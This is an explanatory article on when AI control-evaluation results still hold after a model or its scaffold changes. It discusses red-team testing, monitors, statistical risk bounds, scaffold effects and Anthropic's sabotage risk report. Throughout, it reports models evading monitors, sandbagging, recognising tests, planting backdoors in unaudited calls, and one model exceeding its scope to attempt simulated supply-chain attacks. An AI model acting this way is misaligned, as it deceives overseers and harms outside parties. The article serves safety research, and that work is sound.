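# Reusing control evaluation results when an AI model or its scaffold changes

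## What a control evaluation shows and what an update can change

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an artificial intelligence (AI) system would prevent serious harm even if the model inside the system were working against them. It usually tests an AI agent, a language model that carries out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little human help. An agent's scaffold, which benchmark makers often call a harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory, prompts and permissions. Each control evaluation tests one configuration, which is an exact combination of model, scaffold, safeguards, permissions and environment. Developers often change the configuration by releasing new models, adding tools or replacing safeguards. After each change, someone has to decide whether the earlier result still holds for the system now in use.

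### The assumption, the teams and the outcome

A model is scheming if it covertly pursues aims its developer does not want while appearing to cooperate. A control evaluation assumes that a model may be scheming, without requiring evidence that it is. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, explains in *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* that training may fail to make a model safe, so developers should design protections that would work even if it did. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) make the same assumption about the agents Google uses internally, and compare their approach to a driving instructor who trusts the student but keeps a second set of brakes. The assumption is a precaution and doesn't imply that a model is likely to scheme. When their team analysed a million coding tasks, most of the events that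 its monitoring system flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than adversarial intent.

In a control evaluation, a blue team sets up safeguards and a red team prepares models to cause harm despite them. The safeguards may include monitors (programs, models or people that review an agent's actions or reasoning for signs of harm), human approval for consequential actions, limits on access and a way to shut the agent down. The evaluators count how often the harmful outcome occurs. If the red team fails, UK AISI treats this as empirical evidence that even an adversarial model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in that setting.

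An earlier proposal, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), adds a judge. The red team names a safety property that it expects the model could violate and describes at least one way the model could do so. The judge then decides whether the submission is good enough to count. This repeats until the red team has nothing left that the judge accepts. A pass therefore means that one red team ran out of ideas against one configuration, which is why the proposal lets the red team continue after deployment.

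### Three claims behind a pass

To use a test result to decide whether to deploy a system, a developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Korbak, Clymer and colleagues wrote one in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, arguing that a hypothetical agent at an AI company would not smuggle out sensitive information. Their argument depends on three claims, and the failure of any one would undermine the conclusion.

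The elicitation claim is that the red team brought out the model's full ability to do the harmful thing. If no attack succeeds, the safeguard may be strong, but the red team may also have made a weak effort, or the model may have held back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls deliberate underperformance sandbagging and reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

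The safeguard claim is that the control measures work at least as well in deployment as they did in the test. This claim needs its own support because red teams work in a stand-in for the real environment.

The extrapolation claim comes last. The developer has to use the model's performance in the test to estimate the probability of harm in deployment, conservatively enough that any error makes the estimate too high. The result is a risk bound, which is an upper limit on the probability of harm for a given configuration, stated with a level of confidence.

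### The parts of a configuration

A configuration includes much more than the language model. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness that harmful scheming would require. They could not find a description of the system the argument covered, so they drew a diagram of it with eleven components: the person who sets the task, the person who reviews the work, the scaffold, the assembly of prompts and context, the memory, the language model, access control, the gateway to tools, safety monitors, logging, and incident response. They judged that DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. They made the diagram with little help from DeepMind, but any developer could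 draw a more accurate one for its own system.

The table lists an ordinary change to each part that developers alter most visibly, along with the claim that the change threatens first. Pairing each change with a claim is an inference from the three claims.

| Part | Ordinary change | Claim at risk first |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) | A new model replaces the old one | Elicitation: the red team brought out the abilities of a different model |
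| Weights, slightly adjusted | A short fine-tune (further training) on a company's own documents | Elicitation: the adjustment may alter more than its purpose suggests |
| Tools | The agent gains a web browser | Extrapolation: no attempt in the test used a browser |
| Memory | The agent keeps notes from one task to the next | Extrapolation: single-task tests cannot show what builds up over many tasks |
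| Monitor | A cheaper model takes over the reviewing | Safeguards: the measured detection rate belonged to the old monitor |
| Permissions | The agent may edit a live database that it could previously only read | Extrapolation: harms that were out of reach in the test are now possible |

Most changes affect more than the claim in their row. Shah and Flynn set the required level of monitoring by the model's ability to evade detection, so a monitor that sufficed for the old weights may be too weak for new ones, even if the monitor is unchanged. Fine-tuning can also weaken monitoring. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which monitoring became unreliable after developers used the monitor's scores to optimise the system.

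Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are deliberately adding the abilities whose absence the DeepMind case relied on. Planning, creativity and understanding what other people believe make a product more useful, but they also make a model more capable of scheming. UK AISI observes that each release is usually only slightly more capable than the one before, which is a reasonable argument for using the last result as a guide to the next. But small gains in these abilities add up, so developers who reuse a result across new weights need to state the point at which they will stop relying on it.

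Changes to tools and memory are easier to overlook because the model keeps its name and weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that take part in their own improvement, warns that retained memory, tool policies and workflows can all alter behaviour with the weights unchanged. It recommends testing each accepted update in the configuration that will be deployed. This applies directly to scheming because, according to Barrett and colleagues, a model may learn where it is and who is watching from its prompts, notes or a web page, which a short test of the bare model would miss. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that safety scores from the bare model did not transfer to scaffolded use, and likewise recommends evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold together.

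Anthropic replaced the monitor and widened the permissions of its coding agent, Claude Code, at the same time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records that in March 2026 the agent by default asked the user before every file write and every command. Anthropic then offered an optional mode in which a classifier, a program that labels actions as acceptable or unacceptable, checks each action in place of the user. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this mode was the default on several subscription plans, though business customers on other plans still had to switch it on and users who had set their own default kept that setting. Claude Code was therefore running in at least two configurations at once. The classifier may well be the better safeguard, since people who face constant prompts stop reading them, but a control evaluation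 in which a human approved each step would not show whether it is.

Permissions deserve particular scrutiny, because an agent with enough access needs little skill to do damage. Barrett and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after a faulty code deployment sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The code had privileged access to the market and the ordinary controls failed, even though nobody was hiding anything.

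### What 300 failed attempts establish

If a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a harmful action past the safeguards and every attempt fails, the true success rate could still be above zero.

Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability π, the chance that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of π at which this chance has fallen to some small level α, so that:

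(1 − π)ⁿ = α, and therefore π = 1 − α^(1/n)

With n = 300 and α = 0.05 (95% confidence), the limit is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher than this limit, 300 failures in a row would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the usual shortcut, 3 divided by n, which here is exactly 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 failed attempts, ten times as many.

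The 1% limit applies to a single attempt. If the true rate were 1%, a model that could try 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and 300 variations on one idea are closer to a single attempt than to 300. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than the raw count suggested. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no side effects.

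Now let an update give the agent a new affordance, which is anything the configuration lets the model do, such as reaching the internet. The affordance opens a route to harm that the red team never tried, because it did not exist, and the route works half the time. Write p for the old success rate, q for the share of attempts in which the model takes the new route, and r for that route's success rate. The new overall rate is:

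(1 − q) × p + q × r

If the model takes the new route in 5% of its attempts, the second term adds 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, and the upper limit rises from about 1% to about 3.4%. If the model always picks its best route, q is 1 and it succeeds half the time. The original 300 attempts are still valid evidence about p, but they contain no information about q or r.

The natural figure for a developer to use is 50%, because a control evaluation assumes an adversary, and an adversary does not choose its route at random. UK AISI gives some grounds for a lower figure, arguing that near-term models are unlikely to find the best response to every safeguard and that developers may take a model's known limits into account. This is reasonable, but the developer then needs evidence of those limits from the updated configuration. Without it, the 3.4% figure is a guess about which routes the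 model tends to take.

The bound covers only the attacks that the red team sampled, in the configuration in which it sampled them. NIST, the US standards agency, reports an example from its work on agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when the agency's AI centre designed new attacks for the upgraded model. The model is old, and a control evaluation would treat the model itself as the adversary rather than an outsider, but results from previously tested attacks can mislead in the same way.

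A developer who repeats the whole test after an update can also miss a new attack route. Suppose the new route works half the time and no other route works, but the red team reuses its old attacks and happens on the new route in only one attempt in a thousand. Another 300 attempts would show no success about 86% of the time, and the developer would again report an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate. Five attempts aimed at the new route would expose it with a probability of about 97%. Identifying what the update made possible therefore matters far more than the number of repetitions.

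### Repeat everything, repeat part, or argue

After a change, a developer can evaluate the new configuration from scratch. This can renew the support for all three claims, provided that the red team runs a new search for attacks instead of only replaying old ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* adds that the evaluation must be independent of the scores the developer used to select the update, because a version chosen for passing a test will pass it again. Evaluating from scratch is slow. Barrett and colleagues needed six people, each working about a day a week for three months, for one round of review of one safety case, and they ran no new tests on the model.

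Incremental evaluation re-tests only what a change could have affected, which takes less work than repeating the whole evaluation. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes an evaluation as a chain of inferences and holds that an update requires re-examining only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions it alters. Task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts often remain valid, while claims about a model's outputs need new evidence once the model has materially changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) offers a rough rule for sorting changes to robots. Every safety-relevant change first goes through an analysis of its effects. Minor changes may then need only targeted tests, while changes to a robot's physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

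The sorting is the difficult part. In the example above, the new affordance might well have looked minor to the person who added it. Deciding whether separate evidence about the parts supports a conclusion about the whole is another problem.

The remaining option is to argue that the old result still applies, without running a new test. DeepMind did this when it extended its safety case to "immediate successors" of the tested model within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this boundary was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They want developers to state in advance the model version, deployment context and capability level beyond which the case lapses, and the events that force a reassessment. An argument that the old result still applies needs an invariant, a property that must stay the same for the earlier evidence to remain valid, and someone has to check that it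 did. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests one form of this argument, a comparative claim that the new configuration is no less safe than the previous one.

Outsiders who rely on a developer's model often cannot do any of this, because they do not know what changed. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends a narrower or conditional approval in such cases, and accepts that models will sometimes change too quickly for the intended use to be practical. Fast releases are a reason to test less, but anyone who wants to reuse an old result must still justify doing so.

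## How far results move when only the scaffold or only the model changes

To reuse an old result without new tests, a developer will often argue that the updated system is no more capable than the one the red team tested. Whether that is true can depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. Tests from September 2026 help separate their effects. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, ran one model in two scaffolds, and UK AISI gave successive models the same test.

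### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra writes notes and chooses which to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so the model can still use its earlier work.

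ARC Prize treats only Standard scores as directly comparable, because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so its score shows how well Astra performs with OpenAI's tools. The Standard score is the right one for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter score is usually better for judging a deployed system.

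The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize tested six settings in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
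| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The gain from changing the harness varied from 36 to 81 points. Effort affected scores a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run, which cost about $26,000.

OpenAI had already run a similar experiment on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point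 the same way. Both settings are standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so an evaluator who took 13.3% as Sol's ability would have underestimated the system that customers were using.

News coverage of Astra then mixed the effects of changing the model and changing the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, to a run of Astra with the Provider Adapter and a run of Sol with the Standard harness. It acknowledges that TNW had printed the comparison too. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap is 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points came from changing Astra's harness.

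The Provider Adapter also affects control in a way the scores don't capture. It preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, whereas the Standard harness makes the model use visible notes to retain information. A similar change in a deployed agent could make it more capable while leaving a monitor with less to read, unless the monitor has access to the private reasoning. Even that access may not be enough, since in its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond examining a model's chain of thought.

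A developer can also make a system more capable by letting it run for longer, without changing the weights or the software. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power in agent tests changed the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. Bengio and colleagues list extra computing power at the time of use among the main recent sources of improvement. The description of the tested configuration should therefore include the limit on computing power as well as the model's name.

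### Scaffold changes on safety benchmarks

Puzzle scores measure ability, and a scaffold could change ability without changing safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the source of the earlier advice to evaluate model, prompt and scaffold together, tested safety more directly. It ran six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

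Two of the three scaffolds made little difference. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several agents. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin the study had set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, which divides a task among several workers and combines their answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

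*Safety Under Scaffolding* traces the drop to how the map-reduce scaffold divided up multiple-choice questions. It usually left out the answer options, so the workers treated the questions as open-ended. Changing the format moves safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold, partly because evaluators score the two formats differently. In a separate experiment, a scaffold that gave each worker the whole question barely changed the results, with 837 of 1,100 open-ended answers satisfactory, compared with 843 without the scaffold. Some of the 7.3-point drop may therefore come from the changed question format rather than from the model behaving less safely.

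The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Anyone who assumed that the Llama 4 result carried over to Opus would have wrongly expected the scaffold to improve Opus's score.

None of this tested scheming, and sycophancy is very different from sabotage. There is less evidence on more serious behaviour, but *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on a system in which one agent rewrites another. Contaminated test tasks led the first agent to add a lasting one-line instruction for the second to skip a security check. That line was enough to make later versions, which inherited it, write insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further development on a clean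 benchmark.

### One test, successive models

UK AISI ran the same test on different models. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model given a hard cybersecurity exercise would attack targets outside it. They used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In most of them, earlier attempts at the exercise had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and reply, so nothing real was at risk. The team ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each, and switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity.

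The headline figure counts only the most serious outcome, in which the model tried to plant harmful code in software maintained by people outside the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra did this without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which UK AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

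A model that went through all 100 scenarios five times has 500 runs, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. Even if each scenario is counted only once, leaving about 100 observations per model, a gap of 23 points is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Selection is a more serious worry, because the team singled out ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. If the headline rate includes those ten, removing them would lower it only to about 27%.

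Souly and colleagues are more concerned that Astra may have noticed the simulation. Astra discussed whether its surroundings were real more often than the older models did, and sometimes gave their being fake as a reason to go ahead. This may explain part of the increase, though the team does not claim to know how much. It also makes it harder to treat the test as fixed, because a model that recognises a simulation in effect faces a different test from one that doesn't. Astra's stated reasons are also unreliable. In one run it called a string of characters fake for being one character too short, when the length was correct.

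In another respect the rates are too low, because some runs used up their budget while the model was stuck at an early step. The reported figures are therefore lower bounds on what longer runs would have shown. A better scaffold or a larger budget could raise the rate without making the model any more willing to attack.

The same team then kept the model fixed as Astra and added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten most provocative scenarios, the share of runs in which Astra reached the most serious stage fell from 52% (26 of 50) to 8% (4 of 49). This change was larger than the difference between Sol and Astra, although these scenarios were chosen for their high rates. The added sentence doesn't guarantee a low rate. If the 49 runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the new rate would still be about 18%.

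An unchanged part of the scaffold also had a different effect when the model changed. No person was present in the simulations, so any question an agent asked the user got a stock reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Such replies are standard in agent testing. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so the reply didn't affect them. In the ten provocative scenarios, Astra asked in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated the stock reply as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Astra also attacked in runs where it had not asked, so the reply was not the only cause. But a developer who had tested the stock reply with Sol would have had no reason to suspect it.

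OpenAI reports the opposite ordering from its own test. Its launch announcement for Astra describes an evaluation, also built around difficult or impossible tasks, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI also calls Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, and describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the same card includes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software.

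These results can all be correct. OpenAI's simulation used the company's internal coding tasks, while UK AISI wrote its scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. The two scope tests are harder to reconcile, but if one sentence can move Astra's rate from 52% to 8%, differences in wording and set-up could plausibly reverse the order of two models. Neither "Astra is safer than Sol" nor its opposite is a sound basis for reusing a result without a description of the conditions.

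### "No more capable" describes a pair

Suppose that a red team tested model M₁ in scaffold S₁, and the developer now wants to deploy model M₂ in scaffold S₂. Write c(M, S) for the ability of a model in a scaffold. The argument for reusing the result needs

c(M₂, S₂) ≤ c(M₁, S₁)

A benchmark usually compares the two models in a common scaffold S₀, which supports a different statement:

c(M₂, S₀) ≤ c(M₁, S₀)

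The second statement does not imply the first, because S₀ may match neither the tested nor the deployed scaffold. The claim can fail even when the model has not changed. For example, Astra is far more capable at ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. An older model can also outscore a newer one. Sol with retained reasoning scored 38.3%, more than twice Astra's score at low effort in the Standard harness. This comparison is rough, because the two scores come from different sets of games and Sol did better on the public set.

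The ARC-AGI-3 results show that the separate effects of a new model and a new scaffold can't simply be added together. Starting from Astra at low effort in the Standard harness (17.5%), raising the effort to the maximum adds 45.2 points, and changing the harness adds 80.5. Adding both gives an impossible score of 143.2%, while the measured score was 98.6%. This error is on the safe side because it overstates the model's ability. With Opus and Llama 4, adding the effects would understate ability, which is dangerous. When both the model and the scaffold change, only a test of the new pair can show how they work together.

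Even a perfect measurement of c would not measure control risk, because ARC-AGI-3 has no monitor to evade and no harmful action to attempt, and its games have fixed rules and a fixed goal. The gain of 37 points is good evidence that retained reasoning matters for long tasks, which is a good reason to repeat a control evaluation after adding it. But the gain can't be used to calculate how likely the model now is to get past a safeguard. A benchmark on which the model already scores 99.9% also cannot show further improvement.

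UK AISI's figure comes closer, but it combines how often a model chooses to attack with how often it succeeds, and it was measured with OpenAI's main safeguard switched off. A control evaluation already assumes that the model attacks, so a rise in willingness from Sol to Astra does not change the risk bound. But Astra completed the whole sequence of steps far more often than Sol, which is relevant to the bound and threatens any safety case that relied on Sol's inability to complete it.

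### When an update changes little

Developers can fairly reply that most updates are small and that most results barely change. *Safety Under Scaffolding* gives this some support. Two of its three scaffolds were equivalent to no scaffold on average, and the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This suggests that a team with limited time might do better to test more kinds of behaviour than more scaffolds.

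A margin of 2 points is negligible on the sycophancy benchmark, where a third of the answers are satisfactory, but adding 2 points to the 1% risk bound from 300 failed attacks would triple it. A study can therefore find that a scaffold makes no meaningful difference to a safety score without ruling out a change larger than the risk bound.

A result can also look stable because the evaluators recorded only the final outcome. UK AISI later ran three OpenAI models through Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that reached the end and its update, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. Judged by final outcomes, performance rose sharply from Sol to GPT-6 Astra and did not change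 with the update. But samples this small cannot show that the two Astra models have equal success rates, since 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. Both Astra models also started further inside the network than intended because of a set-up error.

The update cut the median attack time from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cost of a successful run from $429 to $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy had no security staff who could respond, so speed made no difference to the result. But if a company's reviewers examined alerts within 24 hours, they would catch the typical GPT-6 attack before it finished and be too late for the typical GPT-6.2 attack, even though both models had the same perfect score.

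Some of the large changes in results were also easy to explain from what the model received. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 left out the model's earlier reasoning, and the map-reduce scaffold left out the answer options. A developer can look for such changes by comparing the model's full input at each step before and after an update, which takes much less work than a new red-team exercise. That comparison would not have revealed the problem with the stock reply, because the reply was the same for every model and only Astra asked the question.

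## Anthropic's 2025 pilot report: one model's evidence applied to the next

Anthropic spent about six months assessing the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, and released three more models before it had finished. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) built the argument about Opus 4 so that it could also cover later models with similar capabilities and risks. It concluded that the argument covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

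Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible for Opus 4. It gave no probability because it did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) avoids the term "safety case" because it describes the existing level of risk without claiming that this level met a preset limit. Applying the assessment to Opus 4.1 therefore carries over a judgement and the reasons for it, but no bound on the risk.

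### Three claims that depend on each other

Anthropic claims, first, that Opus 4 is unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. The model made basic arithmetic mistakes and sometimes tried to collect payments at account numbers it had invented. Second, Anthropic claims that on complex tasks the model cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. Third, it claims that the model is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions, though it may still misbehave in rare contexts. This last claim rests mainly on an alignment audit that used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model.

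Anthropic had once hoped to make three independent arguments: that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it would not try to, and that someone would catch it if it did. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), by the report's lead author, explains why this failed. Without monitoring, current models can already do a fair amount of harm. Audits can't rule out rare lapses, and no leading developer had all the monitoring infrastructure the third argument needed.

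The final argument combines the three. Because Opus 4 is clumsy, a simple monitor should catch it and a simple audit should detect any deception. A more capable successor would therefore weaken the evidence from the monitor and the audit, even if both stayed the same.

Anthropic's monitor, an earlier model called Claude Sonnet 3.7, caught half of a set of synthetic attacks at a threshold that flagged about 0.1% of ordinary internal traffic. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of detection, a model that made five attempts would escape detection about 3% of the time, but a model that made only one would escape half the time. Routine monitoring ran on only 10% of code edits and commands, although each check also covered the earlier steps of the task. Anthropic considers leaking confidential information, which could take a single simple act, the least well defended of the nine routes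 to harm it examined.

A small test of leaking put Opus 4 in 11 fictional scenarios, ten times each, and the model never leaked anything. If all 110 runs were independent, the formula for zero successes would give an upper limit of 2.7% on the leak rate. If the ten runs of each scenario count as a single observation, the limit rises to 24%. The test used an earlier version of the instructions that Claude Code gives the model, so the configuration was out of date even for Opus 4.

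### The argument from continuity

A deceptive model might have faked the evidence for all three claims. Anthropic's answer draws on experience with Sonnet 3.7, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had been in wide use, and Anthropic and outside researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for misaligned aims in it. It was bad at scheming even when testers tried to elicit it, and it behaved much the same after release as it had in tests. Opus 4 differed from it only moderately in training and scale. If Opus 4 were faking its weaknesses, models would have had to go from unreliable to reliable in one generation, and also become able and inclined to hide the change.

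This argument is useful because Opus 4 could not have tampered with evidence gathered from an earlier model. But Anthropic acknowledges that recent models might have had dangerous goals and not yet been in a situation where acting on them made sense, in which case their record in use would look clean. Anthropic thinks this would take implausibly strong awareness and reasoning for models of this generation. That reply depends on the models' limited capability, so it will weaken as models improve.

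The argument also needs a measure of how far apart the two models are. Anthropic estimated the difference in their effective compute but removed the estimate from the public version. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms.

### More capable in some settings, less in others

SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 3.7 monitored each run and scored it from 0 to 100 for suspicion. An attempt succeeded if the model completed the side task and the run scored below 30, a threshold that kept false alarms under 1%. Anthropic ran the test with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

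| Setting | Sonnet 3.7 evades the monitor | Opus 4 evades the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Extended thinking on, and the monitor reads it | 11% | 0% |
| Extended thinking off, with a hidden scratchpad | 16% | 26% |
| Extended thinking off, no scratchpad | 11% | 17% |

Opus 4 was better at sabotage than Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking off, but worse with it on, because it kept mentioning the side task in its reasoning despite clear instructions not to. The Sonnet 3.7 results could therefore have served as an upper bound for Opus 4 as long as extended thinking stayed on and the monitor could read it. Turning extended thinking off would have raised Opus 4's success rate from 0% to 17% with no change to the weights. Anthropic is not confident that it brought out the model's full ability, so all the Opus 4 figures may be too low.

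Two further tests ranked the models differently. In one, the models tried to do poor research work without being noticed, and they performed about equally. In the other, a model had to plant a backdoor at least once over many separate calls, but never in an audited call. Without any clue to which calls were audited, Opus 4 did worse than Sonnet 3.7. When only evaluation calls were audited and the messages showed whether a call came from an evaluation or a real user, Opus 4 won 75.3% of the longest games and Sonnet 3.7 won 6.3%. The evaluation messages were easy to recognise, but Opus 4 recognised them without writing out any reasoning, and Anthropic called the improvement concerning.

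Which of the two models performs better therefore depends on the skill tested as well as the scaffold. A claim that a new model is no more capable than the old one needs evidence for each skill that the safeguards depend on.

### Why the argument covered Opus 4.1

Anthropic lists thirteen claims that its conclusion depends on and, for each, the circumstances that would undermine the claim unless further investigation restored it. The table shows the conditions that matter most for a new model, with Anthropic's answers for Opus 4.1.

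| Claim | What would undermine it | Answer for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every widely deployed model has had an alignment audit | A new fine-tune, except a small patch that uses under 5% of the original fine-tuning compute | A lightweight audit found no major new concerns |
| The sabotage tests can detect dangerous abilities | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 | No change |
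| The model has no new abilities that defeat the audit | Reasoning gains worth at least three months of early-2025 progress beyond Opus 4 | No gain on SHADE-Arena and a moderate gain on agentic tasks |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility in a risky setting | The same informal oversight |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning, or pretraining gains worth five times the compute | A moderate improvement, with details redacted |

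The first condition applied immediately, because Opus 4.1 was a new fine-tune. Anthropic allows a developer to meet this condition by repeating part of the audit. For a new model fine-tuned from the same base at a similar scale, it suggests automated auditing, a blackmail scenario, a review of the training data and SHADE-Arena. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic lists an automated audit, its published tests of agentic misalignment and SHADE-Arena, but not a review of the training data, though the list may be incomplete.

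Anthropic considered the shorter audit sufficient because, given how it built Opus 4.1, it expected the model to behave much like Opus 4. A weakness of this incremental evaluation is that Anthropic ran fewer tests because it expected the models to be similar, and the results of those tests then supported that expectation. If the expectation had been wrong, a short audit would have been less likely than a full one to reveal it.

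For six of the thirteen claims, Anthropic says only that the release of Opus 4.1 changes nothing. This is reasonable for claims about which governments and rival developers use Claude. It is less obviously reasonable for the claims that ordinary security makes it hard to insert a backdoor or copy the model's weights out, because how hard these are depends on the model's skill. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.1 was moderately better at agentic tasks, but it reports no new test of either claim.

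Some of the thresholds also allow larger changes than they appear to. Opus 4 failed 74% of the time on SHADE-Arena with a hidden scratchpad. A new method would have to halve that rate to 37% to meet the condition, so it could raise the success rate from 26% to almost 63% without meeting it. The compute limit is relative to the last model the argument covered, so three successive models could each use four times the compute of the one before and stay under the limit, even though the third would use 64 times the original compute. The limit on reasoning gains would probably be reached before then, because those gains are always measured from Opus 4.

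None of the thirteen conditions explicitly includes a change of scaffold. A new scaffold could trigger one indirectly, for instance by improving the model's results on a sabotage test, but only if someone reran the test.

### Why it did not cover Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5

Anthropic says it left out Sonnet 4.5 because the model has additional capabilities and greater evaluation awareness, meaning it is better at recognising tests. For Haiku 4.5, it gives only the second reason. It expected that covering these models would require at least minor revisions to the report. Neither model got a row-by-row assessment, as Opus 4.1 did. Of the report's thirteen claims, the closest to these reasons is that the audit can identify dangerous goals in a model of this kind. That claim fails if the model might be deceiving the auditors.

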